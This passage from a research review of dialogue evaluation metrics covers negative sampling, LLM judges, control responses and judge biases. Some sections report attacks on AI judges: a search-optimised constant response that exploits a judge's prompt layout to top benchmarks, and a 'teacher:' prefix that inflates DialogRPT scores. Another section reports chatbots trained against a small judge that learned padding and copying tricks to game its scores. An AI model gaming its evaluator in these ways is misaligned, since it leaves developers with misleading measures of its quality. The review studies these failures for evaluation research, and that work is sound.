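But these gains may overstate what the metrics learned about relevance. After training on adversarial responses alone, RUBER-Large recognised most of them but did much worse on random ones, which should be easier to reject. It may have learned to reject responses that repeat words from the context, and so accepted random responses because they repeat few.

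A network could also do better than guessing by rejecting long responses, since the adversarial responses average 13.8 words and the relevant ones 10.1. Testing DEB on adversarial responses by different writers, matched in length to the relevant ones, would show how much of its improvement remains.

### Negatives from the same speaker

Harder negatives don't have to be written specially. Bak and Oh (2020), in *Speaker Sensitive Response Evaluation Model*, took them from other things the same person had said. Their metric, SSREM, learned from 770,000 Twitter conversations. For each context, the network had to pick the recorded response from five candidates. The other four were:

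- a turn by the same speaker from the same conversation
- a turn by that speaker from a conversation with the same partner
- a turn by that speaker from any of their conversations
- a random turn by someone else

The loss for one context is

−ln( e^f(*c*, *r*) / Σ e^f(*c*, *r*′) )

where f is the network's score, *r* is the recorded response, and the sum runs over all five candidates. If all five score the same, the loss is ln 5, or 1.61. It falls as the recorded response pulls ahead of the others. SSREM's final score averages f with a measure of similarity to the reference, much as RUBER does.

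Bak and Oh trained a second version of the network on random negatives only. Comparing the two versions is a cleaner test than comparing two different metrics. The table gives rank correlations with human ratings.

| Metric | Twitter | Film dialogue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RUBER | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Same design as SSREM, random negatives | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| SSREM | 0.39 | 0.13 |

On Twitter, most of SSREM's advantage comes from the choice of negative examples. RUBER could distinguish recorded responses from random ones, but it did poorly at distinguishing them from other turns by the same speaker. On film dialogue, which none of the metrics had been trained on, RUBER did poorly even with random responses, and SSREM's correlation was low.

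In one example, two people are planning to see a movie. Human raters gave one candidate reply, "That sounds good! Have you seen Thor?", a 5 and another, "The sight is extra beautiful here", a 1. RUBER scored the first reply 0.59 and the second 0.64, while SSREM scored them 0.64 and 0.38, in the same order as the human raters.

SSREM still scored turns copied from the context higher than the recorded response, by 0.01 on average, compared with 0.07 for RUBER. Bak and Oh did not use turns from the context as negative examples, so SSREM was never trained to give copied turns a low score.

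### Unspecific responses

A reply can fit its context and still add very little. *Deconstruct to Reconstruct a Configurable Evaluation Metric for Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (Phy, Zhao and Aizawa, 2020) gives the example of a shop assistant who says that an item is out of stock and asks the customer to come back next week. BERT-RUBER gave "Yes. That would be fine." a score of 0.97 and "Sure. What day is best to come by?" 0.98, while people gave them 0.75 and 1. Both replies follow naturally from the request, so training a metric to reject random responses does little to help it separate them.

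Phy and colleagues' own metric, USL-H, measures specificity separately:

score = α₁*U* + α₂*S* + α₃*SL*

*U* scores whether the response is understandable, using a classifier trained to recognise sentences with missing, repeated or shuffled words. *S* scores whether the response makes sense in context, using a classifier trained on random negatives. *L* measures specificity by how hard the words are for a language model to predict. The α values are weights. Because *L* is multiplied by *S*, specificity adds little to the score of a response that doesn't make sense.

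In the shop example, USL-H scored the two replies 0.67 and 0.71, a small gap but wider than BERT-RUBER's. Across 250 responses, its correlation with people's overall ratings was 0.70. The *S* classifier alone reached 0.69, so the other two parts raised the correlation by only 0.01.

That result is also the best evidence in favour of random negatives. BERT-RUBER did well here too, with a correlation of 0.58, compared with only about 0.01 in the test by Sai and colleagues. The choice of candidate responses likely explains the difference. Phy and colleagues included replies from two retrieval systems, which can pick a human sentence unrelated to the conversation, whereas Sai and colleagues used only neural chatbots. A metric that mainly detects off-topic replies is more useful when more of the candidates are off-topic.

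### When the labels are wrong

Negative sampling labels every recorded response as good and every random one as bad, so some of these labels are wrong. Tao and colleagues point out that a recorded reply may be "I don't know", which fits the conversation but is not what a chatbot's developer wants. A random response can also fit the conversation by chance. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Challenging Instances are Worth Learning*, call these responses fake negatives and list them as one of two risks of negative sampling. The other is that most negatives are too easy.

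Fake negatives are probably the smaller problem when the responses are truly random. Only about 5% of the random responses checked in DailyDialog were acceptable, though that check left out short, generic ones. With millions of examples, a few wrong labels should do little harm if they are spread evenly. Generic responses are more of a concern because they fit many contexts, so the network repeatedly learns to score them low.

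Harder negatives make the task less likely to be too easy, but they are also more likely to be good replies wrongly labeled as negatives, because they are closer to the context. *Pneg* (2022), a study of negatives written by a language model, found this trade-off when people checked negatives for 100 contexts. The model's responses included the most hard negatives, but also slightly more acceptable replies than those from an older method that fills in blanked-out words.

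Harder negatives can make a system worse. *Sparse and Dense Approaches for the Full-rank Retrieval of Responses for Dialogues* (2022) reports that supposedly better ways of choosing negatives made systems that search for a response less effective, and considers false negatives (suitable responses labelled as wrong) as a possible cause. Qiu and colleagues tried to avoid false negatives by giving DialoGPT a garbled version of the context, so that its replies would be related but wrong, and then filtering out any that still fitted the real context.

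*PONE* (2020) describes a metric that replaces random negatives with more carefully chosen ones, adds generated positive examples, and filters out doubtful labels. Phy and colleagues could not reproduce its reported performance. They used a version with only the harder negatives, and its correlation with overall ratings was 0.55, slightly below BERT-RUBER's 0.58.

Harder negatives solve only part of the problem. They helped greatly in SSREM, and in DEB when people had checked them, but automatic methods can't guarantee that a negative is really a wrong response. Harder negatives also don't help when the recorded response is poor, which requires better positive examples, such as the relevant responses that people wrote and checked for DailyDialog++.

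### Newer metrics

*CausalScore* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2024) presents a metric that still uses random negatives, but only for one of its two classifiers. That classifier estimates whether a response depends on a given earlier turn. The other considers two earlier turns together and was trained on 2,444 examples in which annotators had marked the turns that prompted the response. Its negatives include unmarked turns from the same conversation, so a shared topic alone is not enough to identify the marked turns. The metric averages each classifier's probabilities, then takes the mean of the two averages.

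The table shows how closely each version's scores matched human judgments of relevance on three collections of conversations.

| Version | DREAM | ESConv | MSC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both classifiers | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Only the one trained on random negatives | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Only the one trained on marked turns | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.26 |

Most of the metric's performance comes from the classifier trained on marked turns. When Feng and colleagues trained it without the annotations, using the two turns before a response as positives and random turns as negatives, its correlations fell to between 0.11 and 0.13. They attribute the drop to the positives, since only about 40% of the turns two places before a response had prompted it.

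Their comparison includes responses from humans and three chatbots, but no random ones. In one conversation, someone asks how much a flat's rent is. CausalScore gave the human answer the highest score, 0.611, and gave the lowest, 0.557, to a chatbot's reply that the flat looks nice. Its ranking matches people's, though the range of scores is very narrow. DEAM, an older trained metric, scored all four responses between 0.995 and 0.996.

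Vasselli and colleagues did use control responses when they tested two other trained metrics in 2025. One of them, DialogRPT, includes a network trained to tell human responses from random ones. Its rank correlation with ratings of relevance was only 0.16 on DailyDialog and 0.08 on Topical-Chat. In a 2023 competition for chatbots that act as teachers, another team had found that starting a response with "teacher:" could raise its DialogRPT score.

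The other metric, UniEval, answers yes-or-no questions about a response. It almost always scored the human response above a constant one such as "Hello", failing in 6% of cases on DailyDialog and in almost none on Topical-Chat. When the response repeated the last turn of the context, either alone or in front of the human response, UniEval failed in 76% of cases on DailyDialog but only 4% on Topical-Chat. Vasselli and colleagues suggest that Topical-Chat's longer responses make copying easier to detect. Another possible explanation is that UniEval's training examples came from Topical-Chat.

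## Language models as judges of control responses

Trained metrics such as RUBER and DEB learn from examples what a good reply looks like. A developer can instead describe a good reply in words and prompt a large language model to judge whether a candidate fits the description, a method called LLM-as-a-judge. Random responses are a fairer test of such a judge than of RUBER, because a general-purpose model has not been specifically trained to reject them.

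### How a judge scores a response

The judge receives the context, the candidate and a rubric, which is a description of the qualities to look for. A prompt can be very short:

> Read the conversation and the reply below. How well does the reply fit the conversation? Answer with one number from 1 (not at all) to 5 (perfectly).

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so each of the five numbers gets a probability too. A program can take the likeliest number as the rating, but the average carries more information:

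score = Σ *k* × p(*k*), summed over the ratings *k* from 1 to 5

Suppose the judge assigns one reply a 30% probability of a rating of 3, 60% of a 4 and 10% of a 5. It assigns another reply a 60% probability of a 4 and 40% of a 5. The most likely rating is 4 for both, but the probability-weighted averages are 3.8 and 4.4.

The same idea works for yes-or-no questions. Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effectiveness of Large Language Models*, asked open models whether a reply was relevant and used this score:

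P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

Probabilities were not available from ChatGPT or Google's PaLM 2, so each model's ratings were averaged over five requests.

A judge can also compare two responses. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) describes a setup in which the judge may answer only "A" or "B", and the probabilities of the two letters show how strong its preference is. Such judges often favour the response in a particular position. In *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026) found that two small models, Phi-4-Multimodal and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, chose the first of two conversations about 90% of the time.

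The usual remedy for position bias is to run every comparison in both orders, but position can still distort the result. Suppose position alone decides 40% of the pairs and the judge prefers the human response in all the others. A random response then wins one of the two orders in each position-decided pair, giving it a 20% win rate that comes entirely from position. Counting those pairs as ties would make the effect of position visible.

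The ratings also depend heavily on the judge. In *From What to Respond to When to Respond* (2025), GPT-4o gave a set of open-domain chatbots an average of 4.44 for naturalness, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave them 3.01. But they ranked the chatbots almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.92. An average of 3.5 is therefore hard to interpret unless the same judge has also scored random and human responses.

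### Random and mismatched responses

In the most direct test, from 2023, Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues took contexts from DailyDialog and PersonaChat and replaced the original reply with a random one in 1,894 cases. A judge succeeded if its relevance score for the original was more than 0.3 higher than for the random reply. PaLM 2 succeeded in 62.3% of cases, ChatGPT (then GPT-3.5) in 39.1%, the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 in 42.9%, and Baize, another open model, in only 4.3%.

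These figures may understate how well the judges did. A judge that scored every original 0.2 above its random replacement would rank every pair correctly and still get 0%. The test shows that the judges of 2023 often failed to separate original replies clearly from random ones, but it doesn't show how often they scored the random reply higher.

That test did not include GPT-4, though GPT-4's relevance ratings agreed with people's better than ChatGPT's did. A later study, *Emphasising Structured Information* (2024), found that a GPT-4 judge's scores on DailyDialog++ had a rank correlation with human judgments of 0.46 on the standard set and 0.45 on the adversarial set, though the second figure is much less certain. These correlations can't show whether the judge scored random replies too high or good replies too low.

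Tests of newer judges mostly use text other than open-domain dialogue. *Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab* describes an evaluation campaign whose organisers had models rate answers to questions about a set of documents. In one test, the organisers replaced the question or shuffled its words. In another, they shuffled the words of the answer or swapped in material of a different kind. The table gives the average ratings.

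| Judge | Original items | Question altered | Answer or material altered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 27B | 82.9 | 59.4 | 32.9 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 65.5 | 26.4 | 13.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.5 | 57.7 | 55.4 |

All three judges rated the altered items lower than the originals, but Mistral 7B rated them only slightly lower. Gemma gave the originals the highest ratings, but also gave fairly high ratings to answers that no longer matched their questions. GPT-4.1 nano, a small and cheap model, best separated the altered items from the originals. Some of the replacement questions came from the same document, so an answer may occasionally have fitted its new question, but this can't explain Mistral's ratings for shuffled answers.

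A stronger judge did well at a related task in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026). GPT-5 compared pairs of chatbot responses to decide which stayed on topic better or whether they tied. One of the researchers judged 80 pairs by hand and agreed with GPT-5 on 75. This is encouraging, but many pairs may have been easy ties because both responses came from a chatbot answering the same user. The comparison also didn't test responses taken from unrelated conversations.

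Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) included random responses in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*. They hired professional writers to compose hundreds of conversations, mostly about tasks such as choosing a phone or following a recipe. For each turn, people compared the writer's response with a model's response, a random response, or a GPT-4o rephrasing of the writer's response. People rated the random responses lowest and the rephrased ones highest, so the controls worked as intended with human raters.

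The study has no separate judge score for the random responses, but the judge probably handled most of them correctly. When all five annotators agreed, a judge that gave yes-or-no verdicts matched them in 93% of cases, compared with 80% when three or four agreed, and the annotators agreed most often about the random and rephrased responses. However, people found the models' responses about equally reasonable whichever model wrote them. If most responses are acceptable, a judge can match people often by approving nearly everything.

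Judges detect naturally occurring faults less reliably. In *MEDAL*, Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso (2025) collected 600 conversations in six languages between chatbots and a model playing the user. Human experts marked faults such as irrelevance, repetition and lack of empathy, and 12 judge configurations, including GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, looked for the same faults. The judges recognised faultless conversations about as well as people did, but even the best judges had an F1 score below 0.4 for lack of empathy and lack of common sense. F1 combines the share of flagged conversations that had the fault with the share of faulty conversations that the judge flagged.

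Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso also list relevance among the qualities that judges fail to assess reliably. The good results on mismatched answers are consistent with this, because a remark about football in reply to a question about rent is much easier to catch than a reply that drifts slightly off topic.

### Constant responses

In October 2024, Zheng, Pang and colleagues showed in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* that a constant response, which no benchmark should rank near the top, could win. They tested three popular benchmarks that send chatbots a fixed list of requests and use a GPT-4 model to judge the answers. On two, the judge compares each answer with one from a reference model, and on the third it rates each answer out of 10.

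Zheng and colleagues first tried ordinary persuasive texts containing self-praise or requests for a high rating. On AlpacaEval 2.0, these texts had a win rate below 1% with GPT-4 as the judge. They then wrote a text that exploited the layout of the judge's prompt and confused the judge about what it was comparing. They improved this text by automatic search, without access to the benchmark's requests.

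| Benchmark | Constant response, October 2024 | Best verified model at the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, win rate adjusted for length | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto, win rate | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

AlpacaEval 2.0 adjusts win rates for length to stop chatbots from winning by writing more. Because the constant text used to cheat the benchmark was short, the adjustment raised its win rate from 76.9% to 86.5%.

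This failure differs from the one in the DSTC7 challenge, where "I don't know what you mean" beat every submitted system on BLEU-4 without any trickery. A judge that scores constant text highly only when the text is designed to manipulate it has a security problem. A chatbot that wasn't built to exploit the judge would be unlikely to benefit, but people could abuse a leaderboard that accepts anonymous submissions.

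A fixed response with no content can still fool a judge that checks one answer at a time. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested such responses on judges that mark answers as right or wrong. GPT-4o accepted one type in up to 35% of cases. Two large open models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, accepted another type in 60% to 90% of cases. A judge that the researchers had trained to resist such responses did much better.

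The difference may arise because the AlpacaEval judge sees a full answer beside the empty one, which makes the lack of content obvious, while a judge that scores a single answer has nothing to compare it with. Casual conversation is probably harder to judge than either task, because "Sure, sounds good" is a natural reply to many remarks, and a judge may be right to give it a reasonable rating each time. A chatbot's reliance on such replies becomes clear only when someone looks at all its replies together.

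Both the benchmarks and the judges have changed since 2024. The second version of Arena-Hard has 500 difficult requests and 250 creative writing tasks. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) runs it with five newer judges, including DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS 120B. *JudgeArena* (2026) presents software that runs all three benchmarks, by default with an openly available judge, and its developers plan to keep updating it.

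A text written to confuse one model may fail on another, so these changes could have weakened the cheat. They don't prevent it, though, because an attacker could search for a new text that works on the new judge. Measuring how vulnerable the current versions are would require testing them with both the old constant responses and newly optimised ones.

### Human replies against model replies

A chatbot could outscore people on BLEU simply by using common phrases. A language model judge that prefers a chatbot's reply to a person's might be making a similar mistake, or the chatbot's reply might be better. Human raters can help determine which is true if they see the same pairs without knowing who wrote each reply.

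In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, in several ways to write the next turn of a conversation. Two people then compared each version's replies with the recorded ones in 100 DailyDialog contexts and chose the more natural and appropriate reply, or called a tie.

| Version of the model | Win rate against the recorded reply |
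| --- | --- |
| No further training | 36.5% |
| Trained to predict the recorded replies | 47.25% |
| Trained to predict them after reasoning | 49.75% |
| Trained to raise a judge's scores | 0% |

With 200 verdicts per version, each figure has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, which is too large to tell which of the two best versions is better. People found both about as good as the recorded replies. They preferred the recorded replies to those of the untrained version, and never chose a reply from the versions trained on the judge's scores.

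Those versions had scored very well with the judge, another copy of the same small model. The judge rated each reply on how similar it was in meaning to the recorded reply and how much of the recorded reply's information it contained, for a combined maximum of 2. By the end of training, the version that reasoned before replying scored about 1.8, and the one that didn't scored about 1.4.

The models achieved this by writing long, over-polite replies, repeating earlier turns word for word, and putting several possible replies in brackets. The rubric was partly responsible, because a reply with several possible answers is more likely to include the information in the recorded one, and the second criterion does not penalize the rest of the reply. Gandhi and colleagues filtered out some of these tricks and added a reward related to length, but the models learned new tricks.

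The same tricks worked less well on a stronger judge, Claude Opus 4.5. Gandhi and colleagues did not train a model against that judge because of the cost, so it is unclear how long a model would have taken to learn to fool it. Tricks learned against a weaker judge are an easier test than training directly against the judge itself.

People and a language model judge agreed in a study of scripted training conversations. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (Lu, Jeuring and Gatt, 2025) used a negotiation exercise in which a trainee talks to a virtual character. The 38 participants each saw about half of the character's 23 turns, and for each turn they chose between the original line and one by a Llama 3 model fine-tuned on similar exercises. In 20 of the 23 turns, participants chose the model's line less than half the time.

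Gemini 2.0 Flash's judgments largely matched the participants' preferences. Lu and colleagues then used it to judge three more exercises and again found that the human lines kept their quality better as the conversation went on. So a language model judge does not always rate a model's text above a person's. But the human lines here were the best route through a professionally written script, so they are a much stronger control than an offhand remark to a friend.

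Language-model judges did far worse in a 2026 comparison of telephone conversations by Züfle and colleagues. People called either a human agent or one of four AI systems to book or change a flight, and human raters compared recordings of the calls on how well the agent handled the task and how human it sounded. Individual raters agreed with the others in 84.2% of pairs on task handling and 86.7% on sounding human. Qwen3.5-27B, which read transcripts, agreed with the human majority in only 52.2% and 54.2%, close to chance.

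These judges were small enough to run on a laboratory's own computers, and transcripts leave out tone of voice, which must matter for how human someone sounds. The recordings are also of whole task-oriented conversations. The result still shows that anyone relying on a judge's preference between a person and an AI system needs to check it against human judgments first.

### Why a judge might prefer the model's reply

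When a judge rates a model's reply above a recorded human one, the likely reasons are that the model's reply is better, that the judge favors length and polish, or that it favors text resembling its own.

If the model's reply is better, human raters should prefer it too. In the 2019 tests of DialoGPT, human judges found the chatbot's best replies slightly more relevant than real Reddit comments. But in a 2026 experiment on DailyDialog by Gandhi and colleagues, people preferred the recorded replies to those of a 3-billion-parameter model before it was trained on the dataset, and were evenly split afterward. A much stronger model might well beat the recorded replies, many of which are plain textbook phrases, but the experiment did not include one.

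The answer also depends on what raters think a reply is for. In an example from Subasic and colleagues, a customer is shopping for a truck. The human writer recommends a popular model and asks whether the customer has driven one. The language model replies with a numbered list of questions about towing, passengers, fuel and budget. One annotator found the list an unreasonable way to continue the conversation, though a judge looking for thoroughness could reasonably prefer it.

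Length is easier to study because a program can measure it. Züfle and colleagues also used recorded conversations of at least 25 minutes between strangers, who rated them afterwards. Choosing the transcript with more words identified the more successful conversation in 61.3% of ordinary pairs, and in 83.2% of pairs that combined one of the best conversations with one of the worst. Qwen3.5-27B, rating one transcript at a time, reached 62.8% and 90.3%, so on ordinary pairs it was only 1.5 percentage points more accurate than a word count.

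The opposite rule worked for the flight-booking calls, where choosing the shorter call agreed with the human raters on the task in 65.0% of pairs, more than any of the judges did. Strangers who enjoy a conversation keep talking, while a customer wants to book a flight and hang up. A judge with the same bias toward length on both datasets would look accurate on the first and inaccurate on the second.

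Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared judges from 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters and successive releases of a commercial model. The stronger judges were less biased towards long answers and towards answers in a particular position, but still had some of both biases. Developers also use the prompt to try to correct for bias. The GPT-4o rubric in *Data Selection for Multi-turn Dialogue Instruction Tuning* (2026) includes an instruction to lower scores for filler and repetition. This may help, but testing it would require scoring the same replies with and without padding.

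Evidence on the third explanation comes mainly from outside dialogue. Laurito and colleagues (2025) had five language models choose between human and model-written descriptions of products, films and research papers. Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed the results in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*. Each of the five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones between 77% and 95% of the time, while people chose them only 36% of the time.

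Żatuchin then asked whether the models favoured their own text in particular. This requires separating two other effects, since some models write more appealing text and some have a stronger taste for model-written text in general:

share = overall mean + writer effect + judge effect + γ (only when the judge wrote the text) + error

The last effect, γ, which measures a judge's preference for its own text, was 1.9 percentage points across the three datasets, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.8 to 4.6. A large preference of this kind is therefore unlikely in this experiment, though a small one is possible. The models shared a preference for text by any model, which was about ten times as strong as γ.

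Other studies do find that judges prefer their own output. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares a model's scores for its own answers with more trustworthy judgments of the same answers, so that a model doesn't look biased for giving its good answers the high scores they deserve. Some bias remained, and it was smaller in larger models. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that on medical and programming tasks, the bias was stronger when a judge recognised its own output. The bias also grew with the length of the output, which links self-preference to the previous explanation.

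One theory is that judges prefer text that is predictable to them, meaning text with low perplexity. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model. But in the 2026 study of self-preference, some bias remained among texts with similarly low perplexity. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) also found only a weak relationship when judges compared answers across languages, with correlations of about −0.3 to −0.4 between a judge's preference and the difference in perplexity. Predictability may contribute, but it leaves much of the preference unexplained.

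A general preference for model-written text is hard to separate from a preference for polish, because models tend to write polished text. The rephrased responses that Subasic and colleagues collected suggest a way to separate the two. Several judge models could compare a person's casual reply with versions of it that each of them had rephrased, kept to the same length. If every judge rated all the rephrased versions above the original and people did not, the cause would be a shared preference for that style. If each judge rated its own version highest, the cause would be self-preference. Better ideas could not explain either result, because all the versions would make the same point.

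### Old failures and missing tests

A language model that judges replies without a reference doesn't penalise a good reply for differing from the recorded one, or automatically give credit for common words. When developers give the judge a reference, as Gandhi and colleagues did, its scores again depend partly on what one speaker chose to say.

Language models used as judges still overrate responses that copy the context, at least when the judges are small, like the one Gandhi and colleagues used. The larger judges tested in 2026 also still have biases towards length and position, though weaker ones.

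There is surprisingly little evidence on how language models judge random replies in everyday conversation. The direct results on DailyDialog and PersonaChat are from 2023 and concern models that are long out of date. Newer judges can recognise many mismatched answers, so they would very probably rank most recorded replies above random ones. These studies don't measure how often the newer judges would fail, or whether they would rate a strong chatbot above both for good reasons.

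This is partly because researchers have moved on to other faults. In *Soda-Eval*, Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie (2024) argue that older benchmarks concentrate on fluency and relevance, which current chatbots mostly get right, and that coherence and common sense are now harder. This justifies testing judges on subtler faults, but random replies are still useful as a control, even if no chatbot ever produces one.

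*Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (2025) describes a DSTC12 task in which only two teams took part and the organisers' own baseline came first overall. The task ranked metrics by the absolute value of their average correlation with human ratings, so a metric that consistently ranked conversations in reverse order would do as well as one that ranked them correctly. Adding a few random responses as a control would distinguish the two.

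The data for such a test already exists. According to *DRE* (2025), the DailyDialog++ test set has 1,142 contexts with 15 responses each, so a judge could rate all of them in 17,130 short calls. *Designing Precise and Robust Dialogue Response Evaluators* (2020) describes a set of 900 DailyDialog responses, including random, model-written and recorded human ones, each rated for appropriateness by four people. If replies from a current chatbot were added, only those would need new human ratings. Both datasets have been public for years, so a judge may have been trained on them. A careful test would therefore also include some newly recorded conversations.

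## Agreement with human ratings, and scores measured against random and human responses

A metric that scores human responses above random ones may still be useless for choosing between two chatbots, because their responses usually differ much less in quality. Correlation with people's ratings is another check, but it depends on which responses people rate, and including random and human responses can raise it a lot.

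### What the 2016 ratings showed

The volunteers in the 2016 study by Liu and colleagues rated five responses to each context:

- a random response from elsewhere in the test set
- a human response that TF-IDF, a keyword-matching method, picked from a stock
- a human response that the Dual Encoder, a neural network, picked from the same stock
- a response that HRED, another neural network, wrote itself
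- a new response by a human annotator

The researchers chose this mix because it covered the range of quality almost evenly. They dropped two of the 25 volunteers because their ratings agreed poorly with the others'. The table gives the rank correlations between the metrics and the remaining ratings, for 100 responses per dataset.

| Metric | Twitter | Ubuntu |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BLEU-1 | 0.17 | −0.03 |
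| BLEU-2 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| METEOR | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Embedding average | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| Vector extrema | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Greedy matching | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Half the raters against the other half | 0.95 | 0.96 |

With 100 responses, a correlation below about 0.2 could easily be due to chance. No metric exceeded 0.2 on the Ubuntu chats, and the embedding metrics barely did on Twitter. BLEU-2 had the highest correlation, but its 95% confidence interval, roughly 0.17 to 0.52, is too wide to establish that it was better than the embedding metrics. The two halves of the raters agreed almost perfectly, so noise in the ratings doesn't explain the low correlations.

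Even BLEU-2's modest lead came from speaker markers left in the data at the start of each tweet. When two responses started with the same word, the marker and that word could form a matching word pair. After Lowe and colleagues removed the markers, BLEU-2's correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.065, and no version of BLEU correlated significantly any more.

The embedding metrics had nevertheless separated some chatbots by far more than the margin of error, even on the Ubuntu chats. This shows only that those chatbots' responses differ consistently in something that affects the metrics. A word count would separate a talkative chatbot from a terse one just as clearly, but it wouldn't show which is better.

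A later study, *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (2022), also found no word-overlap metric that correlated strongly and positively with human ratings. Those ratings were very consistent, with a correlation of 0.97 between two rounds.

### How the choice of responses changes the correlation

Suppose people rate five responses to one context, and two metrics score them as follows.

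| Response | Human rating | Metric A | Metric B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Model 1 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Model 2 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Model 3 | 4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Human | 5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Correlation over all five | | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Correlation over the models | | 0 | −1 |

Both metrics correlate highly with human ratings over all five responses, but neither helps to choose between the models. Among the models alone, Metric A's scores have no correlation with the ratings, and Metric B ranks the models in the reverse of their rated order. The random and human responses produce the high correlations because they are far apart in both metric scores and human ratings. Using ranks instead of scores doesn't solve the problem, since Metric B's rank correlation over all five responses is still 0.60.

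Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, give a more extreme example. If half the responses in a test came from professional writers and the rest were ungrammatical nonsense, a simple grammar checker would do extremely well.

The pool used by Liu and colleagues included both random and human responses, which should have helped the metrics. The low correlations are therefore stronger evidence against the metrics than they would be for a pool of similar chatbots. High correlations from a mixed pool are less convincing. For example, the trained metric USL-H reached a correlation of 0.70 on the deliberately mixed DailyDialog responses that Phy and colleagues collected, but Durmus and colleagues measured only 0.09 on a different set. The raters and their instructions also differed, so the mix may not explain the whole drop.

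Durmus and colleagues found that on Topical-Chat, a simple combination of a response's length and perplexity, neither of which uses the context, agreed with human ratings better than any of the trained metrics they tested. Comparing any new metric with simple measures like these is useful, because a correlation of 0.3 is less impressive if a word count achieves the same.

Lowe and colleagues' tests of ADEM, the metric trained on human ratings, also show a lower correlation with human ratings within a single source of responses. They trained versions of ADEM that each left out one of the four sources. On average, these versions had a rank correlation of 0.36 on responses from all four sources, but only 0.15 on responses from the source left out. The drop may be partly because ADEM was not trained on that source. But testing on one source also removes easy distinctions, such as that between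 a person and a keyword-matching program.

Whether a quality seems worth measuring can also depend on the type of response. *Predictive Engagement* (2019) reports that adding an engagement score improved agreement with human ratings for human-written replies. It made little difference for a chatbot's replies, perhaps because many were off topic.

One way to avoid these effects is to compute the correlation only among models' responses to the same context, so that neither random responses nor differences in difficulty between contexts can raise it. *REAM♯* (2021) does this with 14 model responses per query.

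### Outliers in translation and other tasks

Translation researchers have studied the same problem using each system's average score. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, reanalysed the results of a 2019 competition. On English to German, two of the 22 systems were much worse than the rest. The table shows how much the correlations with human scores depended on those two.

| Metric | All 22 systems | Without the two outliers |
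| --- | --- | --- |
| BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| ESIM | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 |

The machine translation metric YiSi-2 compares a translation with the source text, much as a coherence score compares a response with its context. It correctly gave the worst system a low score, but its scores for the other systems were unrelated to their quality. An outlier can also make a metric look worse than it is. On English to Russian, YiSi-2 gave one poor system a very high score, and removing that system changed its correlation with human ratings from −0.77 to 0.13.

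Mathur and colleagues identify outliers from the human scores alone, so that they don't discard a system just because a metric misjudged it. For each system's score *s*, they calculate

z = (*s* − median) / (1.483 × median of |*s* − median|)

and remove the system if *z* is above 2.5 or below −2.5. This wouldn't help in the five-response example, where the random and human responses have *z* values of only −1.35 and 1.35. They aren't outliers, because the models fill the space between them. Researchers who include such controls therefore need to report a separate correlation for the models.

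According to *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026), translation researchers responded to the outlier problem by adopting pairwise accuracy, the share of system pairs that a metric puts in the right order. This measure doesn't depend on how far apart the systems are, but easy pairs can still inflate it. Metric B orders seven of the ten pairs correctly, but all seven include a random or human response, and it gets all three pairs of models wrong.

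Durmus and colleagues found this pattern in real data on news summaries. DAE, a trained metric of whether a summary is faithful to its article, ordered 80% of all system pairs correctly. Among the systems that wrote faithful summaries mostly in their own words, it ordered only 38% of pairs correctly, below the 50% expected by chance. These were the most advanced systems, and so the ones developers most wanted to compare.

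In grammatical error correction, the uncorrected input is an outlier very similar to a copied context. *Revisiting Meta-evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction* (2024) reports that including it as if it were a system's output inflates the metrics' correlations with human judgments.

The mix of systems in a test can even determine which metric ranks highest. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (Shayegh, Peter and colleagues, 2025) showed that a test favours metrics of accuracy if its translation systems differ more in accuracy than in fluency, and metrics of fluency if they differ more in fluency. Random responses differ from human ones in relevance but not in fluency, so adding many of them to a dialogue test should favour metrics of relevance.

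*RECOM* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026) suggests that telling real responses from random ones can require a different metric than telling models apart. The researchers had five open models answer 11,528 questions from Reddit and compared the answers with the replies people had posted. As a random control, they paired each question with the same model's answer to a different question. They measured differences with Cohen's *d*, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the scores.

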